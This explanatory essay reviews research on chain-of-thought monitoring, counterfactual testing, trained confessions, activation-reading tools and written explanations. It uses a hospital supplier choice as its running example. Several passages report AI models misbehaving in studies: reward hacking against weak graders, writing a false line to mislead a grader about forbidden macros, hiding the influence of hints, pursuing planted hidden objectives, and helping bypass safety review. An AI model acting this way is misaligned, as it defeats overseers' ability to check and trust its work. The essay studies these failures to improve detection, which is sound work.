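An influence can be harder to detect in an AI's reasoning when it comes from a passing detail than when it comes from an open instruction. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested an automated monitor that read the reasoning to look for both kinds of influence. In two of four settings, its detection rate was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for the passing detail. The order of two bids is more like a passing detail than an instruction, so tests that use open instructions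 may lead a hospital to overestimate how often a monitor would detect its influence.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that this work makes the chain of thought look worse than it is, because the usual hints are so simple that a model has no need to write about them. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) also tests harder hints, on mathematics problems that the models could not solve on their own. Each problem came with a clue to the answer, and some clues were themselves puzzles. One clue gave the answer as the length of a certain phrase plus 4,002.

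METR collected 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three of these runs had reasoning that plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than that of most hint tests, because a model that works through the clue's arithmetic passes even if its reasoning never mentions the clue. METR defends the looser standard by arguing that a monitor needs to notice what a model is doing, and can often do so even when the reasoning doesn't mention the clue.

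It also presents an automated detector that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. The detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on easy clues, which often went unacknowledged in the reasoning.

The mathematics problems probably made detection easier, though. When a model fails to solve a problem but still gives the right four-digit number, the mismatch between its working and its answer is a warning. The choice between two suppliers leaves no such mismatch, because A's price and warranty are good reasons to choose A whether or not they influenced the recommendation. METR also used a rather unnatural prompt to make models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that the prompt could have made them mention the clues more often.

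A broader set of tests also gave encouraging results. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well an automated monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of test in the suite. The first changes the input and checks whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the model. The second uses problems with a known set of solution routes and looks in the reasoning for the one the model took. The third looks for evidence that the model's decision relied on a known property of the output, such as a flaw in how a task is scored.

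Guan and colleagues found frontier models fairly monitorable, with overall scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 85% and clears 90% would score about 0.77. They also found longer reasoning generally easier to monitor. Developers still use the suite, for example in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

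A good average score across many kinds of task can hide poor detection in the tasks that matter to an approver, such as those that involve a model's own preferences. When Betley and colleagues applied the first kind of test to the giraffe bets, the results resembled their earlier ones, and Claude models were generally the hardest to monitor.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests on different grounds. They argue that text can't capture everything a model computes in parallel, so an account that omits a hint may be incomplete but still faithful. On multi-step questions, other measures rated as faithful many of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test, including more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed more computation to answer, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

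Some omissions may therefore come from tight length limits, which a deployer can raise. But whether an account is incomplete or unfaithful matters much less to the purchasing manager than to a researcher, because if it leaves out the order of the bids, the manager can't see the problem either way. An omission is harmless only if the missing factor didn't change the recommendation, and in a successful hint test, the hint did change it.

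The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because a single recommendation can involve both steps the model has to write out and a choice it could make immediately. The hospital's system might need to write out its calculation of the total cost of 80 pumps under a complicated discount, and the manager could probably trust that part to show where the figure came from. The final preference for A could still depend on something the system doesn't need to write out.

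Automated monitors work better when they can read a model's reasoning, even if that reasoning is incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2026 METR study in which access to the reasoning raised the monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. But *Embedded Assessments* also reports that OpenAI's Astra is substantially better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without written reasoning. A model's successor may be able to silently do a calculation that the earlier model had to write out, so the hospital would have to test again after each upgrade.

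## How can an unstated influence be brought to the approver's attention?

Researchers have developed several ways to find influences, such as the order of the hospital's bids, that a recommendation's stated reasons leave out. Some methods rely on the recommending model to describe itself accurately, while others involve observing its decisions from outside or examining its internal activity.

### Changing one input and running the system again

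For a counterfactual test of the order, someone at the hospital or the software company runs the system many times on the same two bids, with A's bid first in half of the runs and B's in the other half. Suppose the system recommends A in 140 of 200 runs when A's bid comes first, and in 80 of 200 when B's does. The rates are 70% and 40%, so the order makes a difference of 30 percentage points. The 95% interval is

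0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.30 ± 0.09,

or about 21 to 39 points. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference this large.

One run in each order would prove little, because the system's answers vary even when the order stays the same. With the rates above, the two runs would disagree 54% of the time. They would also disagree about 50% of the time if the system ignored the order and recommended A in 55% of runs. A manager who reruns the system once and gets a different answer learns that the recommendation is unstable, but almost nothing about why.

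After the full test, the manager could read one sentence: "The system chose A in 70% of runs with A's bid first and in 40% with B's bid first." Across both orders, the system chose A in 220 of 400 runs (55%). That is only a slight preference, so the manager can reasonably decide on other grounds.

Smaller effects cost more to detect because they take more runs. With only 30 runs in each order and the same rates, the interval would stretch from about 6 to 54 points. To get an interval that excludes zero for a difference of 3 points, the hospital would need more than 2,000 runs in each order. Arcuschin and colleagues, who mostly found hidden effects of about this size, tested factors on up to 2,500 applications each. They saved about a third of the runs by checking the results in stages and stopping early when the evidence for an effect was already strong or a factor had almost no chance of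 reaching significance. If a run costs 5 cents, 400 runs cost 20 euros, which is trivial for a 384,000-euro contract but not for an order of printer paper.

A bigger limitation is that somebody has to think of the order as a possible influence before anyone can test it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work. Their pipeline collects 30 responses to the same prompt, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and flags unexpected behaviour. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collecting new responses each time, and another model reviews the evidence. A complete investigation costs about $1–2.

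In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In another, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing the phrase to "I love being accepted", an edit few human testers would have tried, kept the story a comedy.

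However, these investigations start from a response that looks odd, and a recommendation to buy from supplier A doesn't look odd. Karvonen and colleagues also expect many of the pipeline's explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, and they treat only the measured effect of each edit as reliable.

### Showing records of instructions and interests

The purchasing software could also show the manager what went into the recommendation. Each time the software calls the model, it sends the deployer's standing instructions, the bids and any web pages it has found. It can store an exact copy of this text, along with the model's version. The software company would have to disclose any interests that the text doesn't mention, such as a commission. The manager might then read: "Standing instruction: 'Feature supplier A where suitable.' The operator of this software earns 2% on A's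 sales."

These lines come from the company's files and contracts, so they can be right even if the model would have left them out. They are only as complete as the company makes them. Storing the text costs little, but the company may consider its instructions a trade secret, and someone has to keep the list of interests up to date.

A record doesn't show which parts of it affected the model's output. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that helped an employee covertly bypass safety review and legal oversight. Their pipeline traced this behavior to a line in the standing instructions telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". An approver who read that line would probably have thought it harmless. At the hospital, the record would show that A's bid came first, but the manager would have no reason to notice the order. Only a counterfactual test would show whether such a detail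 had an effect.

Preferences that a model acquired in training don't appear in these records, but the developer's training data may explain them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) investigates why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. It reports finding training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

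The researchers also had AI agents audit a modified Claude model for a hidden motive. They had trained the model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes because this supposedly raised its score. Agents that could search only the earliest training data often found the explanation almost immediately, in documents about a made-up academic paper that listed the errors. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later data. An approver who receives every available record could likewise search the wrong ones.

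### Showing the chain of thought or a summary of it

The model generates its chain of thought anyway, so showing it to the approver adds almost no work beyond reading it. But some providers offer only a summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries for Claude models were about a fifth as long as the full reasoning.

Anthropic's developer guide states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the summarising model determines which ideas are key. Suppose the hospital system's reasoning runs to 50 sentences and one mentions that A's bid came first. A sensible summary would keep the sentences about price, delivery and warranty but could easily omit that one. The manager can't reliably avoid this by asking for the full reasoning in the answer, because several of Anthropic's newer models may refuse.

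Even the full text can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrongly calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then used the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. A careful reader can spot this because the steps contradict each other. In another case, a model received a hint that the answer was 4 and worked backwards to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to 4. A reader would have seen only an ordinary calculation, but the researchers discovered the backward working by analysing the model's internal activity.

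The reasoning a model writes out can strongly affect its answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted hints into models' reasoning. The models included a particular element in more than 99% of their answers before the hints were inserted, but two models from Alibaba's Qwen family included it in fewer than 15% afterwards. So if the hospital system's reasoning mentions the order of the bids, the manager should take that seriously.

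Training can also change how openly a model writes about an influence. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested an open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of its training. After learning to imitate example answers, the model followed planted hints most often but concealed their influence least. After the next stage, which taught it to prefer some answers over others, it followed hints less often but was more likely to conceal their influence when it did. The final stage didn't reverse this. The test used only 100 questions, but it suggests that a developer could make a model's reasoning less informative without intending to.

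### Training a model to report what influenced it

Asking an untrained model about itself works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared what models predicted they would do in a described situation with what they actually did. When the researchers asked directly, the correlation was only 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models also understated how often they would behave harmfully. Asking them about a generic model instead removed most of the understatement, but the correlation was still only 0.16.

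Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to train a small Llama model to acknowledge influences. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task properly. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers gave the model questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and collected the cases in which it followed a hint without acknowledging it.
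2. Another model edited the reasoning so that it named the hint as the reason for the answer, and the researchers trained the Llama model on these edited examples.
3. They then trained it further with a deliberately flawed scoring system that rewarded it for following hints, including kinds it had not met in the second step.

The model acknowledged the influence of those new kinds of hint in 8% of cases at the start, 43% after the second step and 94% after the third. The table compares this model with two other versions after the third step. An undetected case is an answer that follows a hint without acknowledging it.

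| Training before the flawed scoring | Influence acknowledged | Undetected cases, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| To acknowledge hints | 94% | 6% |
| None | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore hints | 1% | 99% |

All three versions ended up following nearly every hint, so they differed only in whether they disclosed it. Before the flawed scoring began, training the model to ignore hints had worked better than training it to acknowledge them, leaving 2.5% of cases undetected rather than 6%. Removing an influence can therefore be better than disclosing it, provided nothing brings it back. The hospital could remove the influence by always running the system on both orders and combining the results.

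A trained model can also report influences that had no effect. After the second step, the model reported being influenced by about 40% of the new hints that had changed its answer and about 3% of those that hadn't. If 10 of the hospital's 100 recommendations had a hidden influence, the manager would receive about four correct warnings and three false ones. By the end of the third step, the model reported an influence almost every time. In one answer, it wrote "I'm biased toward one of the first options". The purchasing manager needs this kind of disclosure, but Turpin and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was true or the model had only learned to write such sentences.

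OpenAI trains models to write a separate report, which it calls a confession, after they have answered. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the report lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties or conflicts. The training rewards the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. The researchers expect honesty to be the easiest way to earn the reward, because a model that took a shortcut can show what it did, whereas a model that lies has to write a report that holds up when checked.

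In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact numbers of words. It learned to fool a weak grading model by adding false counts, such as "(12)" after a sentence of a different length. The same grader judged the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The grader couldn't count words well enough to find the errors itself, but it could confirm an error that a confession pointed out.

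In a later analysis with improved training, Barak and colleagues found that models admitted bad behaviour more often when it had occurred, though results on one test appeared to get worse. Confessions also work when the model writes no chain of thought. But they are more likely to omit failures caused by confusion than intentional ones, and a system swayed by the order of the bids may not have intended to be, so its confession could leave that influence out.

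In tests, automated monitors were often worse at detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer when they read the model's confession than when they read its chain of thought. Barak and colleagues don't find this surprising, because they designed confessions to report wrongdoing. They also warn that a model might be honest only about what people thought to ask. In that case, the hospital would need to think of the order of the bids as a possible influence before it could ask about it, just as it would before running a counterfactual test.

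Training a model to admit one kind of fault can lead it to admit others. *Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) trained models to admit factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives. These models scored 0.98 on a measure that penalises both missed objectives and false alarms (1 is perfect), while a model without this training lied and scored 0. Chaurasia, Tan and Li report in *off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that, as a side effect, this method leads the model to make more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids such side effects by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that is inactive while the model does its normal work.

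Models sometimes confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model falsely confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including self-promotion and inventing citations, on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%.

It's also unclear whether a model has any special insight into its own decisions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't seen in training, but did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. In a further test, a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well as the first model did. *Split Personality Training* cites earlier studies that did find special insight, so the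 question isn't settled. If models have no such insight, the hospital could just as well ask an outside model what probably influenced the recommendation.

### Asking a second model for the opposing case

A second model could read both bids and the recommendation and then write the best case for supplier B. The manager would see a short argument for each supplier. This takes a few extra model calls and adds some reading time.

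*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on whether AI debate improves human judgment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic was true. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When a single copy argued for one statement and answered the person's questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

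The improvement is encouraging, but final accuracy was still only about 8 points better than tossing a coin. Readers probably started below 50% because the experiment included many people who held false beliefs about the topic. Groups that read a debate and took a weighted vote did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate worked better than a single AI adviser, this time on claims about COVID-19. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the single adviser argued against their initial belief. An ordinary AI recommendation resembles the single adviser more than the debate.

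The hospital can't assume that an AI judge would benefit from reading a debate as much as the manager would. Carro and colleagues found that, in one setting, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not statistically significant. They also cite a study in which debate helped only when the debaters could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. A purchasing manager may know the hospital's needs better than either model does.

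Debate addresses whether A is the right choice, not why the system chose it. The critic would probably mention B's longer warranty but wouldn't discover the effect of the order. That may be enough for this decision, because a manager who switches to B avoids the loss without knowing what caused the error. But the hospital would learn nothing about the next recommendation. And if both models come from the same developer and share a preference for A, the critic might make a weak case for B.

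### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool, the natural language autoencoder, that describes them in words. One model turns a list of activations, h, into a short text. Another model sees only that text and tries to reconstruct the list. If ĥ is the reconstruction, training rewards the pair for making the error

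‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. A text that captures more of what h contains makes reconstruction easier. The method doesn't need the recommending model to be honest, because it doesn't ask that model to explain anything.

The tool has found motives that models left out of their text. In one task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. It didn't explain this in its text, but the tool's descriptions included reasoning about a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead the grader.

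In another test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number when even numbers would earn a reward under its standing instructions. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the tool's descriptions of the model's activations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the difference back into activations and added it to the model's own. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did. The result is better evidence than the descriptions alone because it shows that the activations they described affected the answer.

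The tool also let the agents auditing the modified Claude model identify its hidden motive without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a result closer to the hospital's problem. Researchers trained two models to pursue hidden objectives, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. They found internal features at least five times as active when a model pursued the planted objective as when it didn't. Suppressing these features stopped the promotion completely without affecting the comparison answers.

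Results on ordinary influences are much weaker. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. Adding any of three tools for reading activations, including the natural language autoencoder, did not improve the agent's predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but when the detail did change the behaviour, they included that connection in only 0.6% of cases.

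Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to improve the tool and found the same weakness. They showed a small Qwen model 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model answered wrongly, another model had to judge from the tool's description whether the square had caused the error. The researchers checked these judgments against a counterfactual test. Their changes improved many other results, such as the accuracy of the descriptions, but did not improve these judgments. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different input.

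Planted motives are probably easier to find because they bring in ideas that appear nowhere in the prompt. If a description of the hospital's system mentioned a dessert brand, an auditor would immediately be suspicious. A mention that A's bid came first would show only that the system had registered the order, not that the order affected its choice.

The descriptions also contain many false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar tool whose descriptions identified the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though simpler methods were better at classifying what those activations represented.

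With a commercial model, the manager would depend on the developer, which could at best pass on a finding such as "The model often represents its developer's interest when it compares suppliers." Describing every word of a long document also takes too much computation, although Bazzani and Mossing reduce the amount by averaging activations over longer stretches of text.

### Which methods depend on the model's honesty?

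| Method | What the approver has to trust | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual test | That the tester changed only one thing and ran the system enough times | Anyone who can rerun the system |
| Records of instructions and interests | That the deployer disclosed everything relevant | The deployer, or the developer for training data |
| Chain of thought or summary | The recommending model's written reasoning, and the summarising model if there is one | The model's provider |
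| Trained self-report | The recommending model's honesty and its insight into itself | The developer |
| Critique by a second model | The second model's knowledge and independence | Anyone with access to another model |
| Reading internal activity | The accuracy of the tool, but not the recommending model's honesty | The developer, or anyone if the model is openly downloadable |

Even a source that the manager shouldn't trust on its own can suggest something to test. If a confession, a critic or the chain of thought mentions the order of the bids, the hospital can run the 400 trials and measure the effect, whether or not the source is honest.

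Identifying possible influences may not require advanced tools. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of strange behaviour. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But a plausible recommendation for supplier A is unlikely to prompt anyone to look for a hidden cause. The hospital would do better to have a model list possible influences for every kind of recommendation it receives, and test the most likely ones before anyone notices a problem.

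## Do written reasons help approvers reject bad recommendations?

Almost every AI recommendation already comes with a paragraph of reasons, and most methods of finding hidden influences would add more text for the purchasing manager to read. This text is useful only if it helps the manager tell bad recommendations from good ones. In several recent experiments, reasons made people accept more of both good and bad recommendations. In one experiment, which used logic questions, reasons clearly helped people tell them apart.

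### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, describe a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals and made 3,002 decisions, some without AI, some with a language model's bare recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some with a recommendation and written reasons for it. According to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, the model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and each evaluator worked under two of these three conditions, chosen at random.

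*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary of the study's newest version by the technology company Okoone, reports that evaluators who saw no AI advice reached the same decision as the model 54% of the time. Agreement rose to about 75% when evaluators saw a recommendation, with or without reasons.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that bare recommendations improved the quality of evaluators' decisions, measured against the judgments of four experts, but recommendations with reasons did not. Reasons made evaluators especially likely to follow a recommendation to fail a proposal. Evaluators who saw reasons therefore advanced fewer weak proposals, but they also rejected substantially more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Overall, evaluators agreed with the AI about as often with reasons as without them, so the reasons seem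 to have mainly changed which recommendations they followed.

The 2025 version instead found that both AI groups outperformed people working alone, and that reasons increased compliance without further improving decision quality. The two versions agree that reasons were no better than a bare recommendation, but disagree on whether AI with reasons was better than no AI. Neither Wright nor Okoone explains the change. Similar numbers could produce both findings. Suppose people made good decisions 60% of the time alone, 66% with bare recommendations and 63% with reasons. Whether the 3-point gain from AI with reasons counts as an improvement would depend on the benchmark and the statistical test. The newest version is the better guide, but the benefit of AI with reasons over no AI remains uncertain.

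The benchmark is also only four people's opinion, because nobody yet knows which of these early proposals would have succeeded. Similarly, if the hospital's system wrongly recommends rejecting a supplier and the manager agrees, the hospital will probably never find out, because it won't have used that supplier's pumps.

### More persuasive reasons

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether the style of the reasons matters. They asked 320 people recruited online to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts, such as the student's study time and absences, and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group was given no reasons, while the others read reasons in a neutral,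 persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The reasons appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often when it gave neutral reasons (p = 0.03), and possibly when it gave persuasive ones (p < 0.09). The effect weakened with the extreme style, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. They also took much longer to decide after reading reasons in that style.

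Following a fairly accurate AI more often would normally improve accuracy. Let x be the increase in how often people follow correct predictions, and y the increase in how often they follow wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accuracy changes by

0.7x − 0.3y,

so it stays the same when y is about 2.3 times x. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance did come from wrong predictions. But if x and y were both 5 percentage points, accuracy would rise by only 2 points, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that. The result therefore doesn't rule out a small benefit.

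Accuracy can also stay the same while losses rise sharply. If reasons made the purchasing manager more trusting, rejections might fall from 6 bad and 4 good recommendations to 4 bad and 2 good. The manager would still be right 92 times out of 100, but the hospital's cost would rise from 220,000 to 310,000 euros.

Older research had already raised doubts about explanations. At the time, these were often lists of the factors that most influenced a prediction. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study in which explanations could make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was correct. A 2022 meta-analysis cited by Marusich and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI's prediction often did not improve decisions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites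 a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Language models have since made explanations much more fluent, but this did not make people better at spotting errors in the experiments at MIT Solve and by Marusich and colleagues.

### Logic questions, visual puzzles and skin lesions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with visual puzzles. The LSAT questions present a short argument in words, while the puzzles show a grid of shapes and ask people to choose the missing one from eight options. Each group had 20 people. Each person answered ten questions, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

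| Task | What people saw with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Reasons written by AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Reasons written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
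| Visual puzzles | Reasons written by AI | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

On the logic questions, the AI's reasons helped people both to accept right answers and to reject wrong ones. People who saw reasons wrongly rejected 10.8% of the AI's right answers instead of 37.5%, and corrected 47.5% of its errors instead of 27.5%, though that still left more than half uncorrected. They may have noticed more errors than they corrected, because someone who rejected the AI's wrong answer but chose another wrong one doesn't count as having corrected it. This was the only group that did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

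On the visual puzzles, neither reasons nor probabilities improved accuracy significantly over the answer alone. People who read reasons corrected the fewest errors, 13 of a possible 80, while people who saw probabilities corrected 30. The differences in correction rates were not quite significant (p = 0.055). In a separate study, 27 people solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation next left their accuracy about the same (48.8%) but made them more confident, which the answer alone had not done.

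The first version of this paper, titled "The Persuasion Paradox", claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers revised it in August 2026, dropping the word "persuasion" and concluding that no single form of support works everywhere. The revised conclusion fits their data better.

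Cohen and colleagues can't say why reasons helped on only one task, because the two tasks also used different AI models, explanations and probabilities. All participants were students with backgrounds in science or engineering. For the logic questions, the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of them may be a copying mistake, but further tests support the difference in accuracy.

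The effect of written reasons seems to depend on the reader's knowledge as well as the task. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which lay people and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, its answer reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without reasons and 21.1% with them. When the AI was right, its answer helped lay people more with reasons than without. The physicians were harder to mislead. The AI improved their accuracy by 17.7% with reasons and 25.8% without, but the difference was not statistically significant. Reasons did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

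Medical training doesn't always protect people from bad recommendations, though. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Telling approvers how reliable the system is

A disclosure can also describe the system's past performance. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of doing this. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Showing its performance on similar earlier cases improved them, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

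Suppose 90 of the AI's last 100 recommendations to the hospital were good. From that figure alone, the manager would put the chance of a bad recommendation at 10% every time. Now suppose the two bids were within 3% of each other on price in 40 of the 100 cases, and those cases included 8 of the 10 bad recommendations. The chance of a bad recommendation is then 20% when the bids are close and about 3% otherwise. If the manager refused only the recommendations on close bids, he or she would catch 8 bad ones and reject 32 good ones, at a total cost of 260,000 euros. Refusing every recommendation would cost 450,000 euros.

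Wang's participants made better decisions but did not feel they understood the system any better. Asking managers which disclosures they find helpful is therefore a poor way to decide what to disclose. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also found that people undervalued explanations even when the explanations improved their accuracy.

A stated probability could help in the same way as a record of similar cases, if it is lower for bad recommendations than for good ones. On Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than people who saw only the answer. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. The researchers calculated that using the AI's answer when its top probability was well above its second, and the person's answer otherwise, would have raised accuracy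 from 60.5% to 69.5%. They applied this rule to answers they had already collected, so it still needs a test with new participants.

Marusich and colleagues describe two other studies with encouraging results. In their own 2024 experiment, people made better decisions when a prediction came with information about its uncertainty. In a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson, a persistent disclaimer tended to help people rely on a language model when they should. Other interventions reduced overreliance but slowed people down. A disclaimer that is the same for every answer can't show which answers are wrong, so it probably works by prompting people to check.

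### Choosing which facts to show

Instead of writing reasons, a system could point the manager to a few important facts in the bids. In a mathematical model by Guo and Spiess, an algorithm reads everything about a case and highlights a limited number of facts for a person who doesn't have time to read it all. The algorithm can't invent facts, but its selection can still mislead.

The effect of a selection depends on how the reader interprets what is missing. Let X be all the facts of a case, I the set of facts that the algorithm highlights, and X_I what those facts are. The rule σ determines which set it highlights. A naive reader forms the belief

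P(X | X_I),

which uses only the highlighted facts. A sophisticated reader forms the belief

P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I),

which also takes into account that the algorithm chose those facts and left out the others.

Suppose 20% of suppliers have a poor delivery record, and the system's summary of supplier A doesn't mention delivery. A naive manager still thinks there is a 20% chance that A's record is poor. If the system highlights 90% of poor records and never mentions good ones, the true chance is

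(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 2.4%.

But suppose someone designed the system to sell A's pumps, and it mentions 75% of good records and no poor ones. The chance is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

The manager can't tell whether an omission is reassuring or alarming without knowing the rule for what the summary includes. A line such as "This summary always shows delivery records below 70% on time" would help.

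Guo and Spiess prove that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can work arbitrarily badly for naive ones, who take the highlighted facts at face value. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers can also take an impractical amount of computation. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

In data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price, because some facts mislead more than they help.

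These readers were simulated, and the model assumes that the algorithm and the reader have the same goal. The algorithm also seems to have access to the price of each home, so it can choose facts that point towards the right answer. The hospital's system can't determine in advance which supplier will turn out better, so the facts it selects would probably be less helpful.

### The cost of checking

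Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* presents a promising answer to the question of why reasons help in some experiments and not in others. Vasconcelos, a researcher, says people are more likely to engage with an explanation when that is easier than doing the task themselves. In one earlier experiment, people could check an AI's work on a reading task either by doing the task or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so unsurprisingly they simply accepted the AI's decision.

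The idea can be written as a rule. Checking is worthwhile when

p × s × L > c,

where p is the chance that the recommendation is bad, s is the share of bad recommendations that the check would expose, L is the loss avoided by catching one, and c is the cost of checking.

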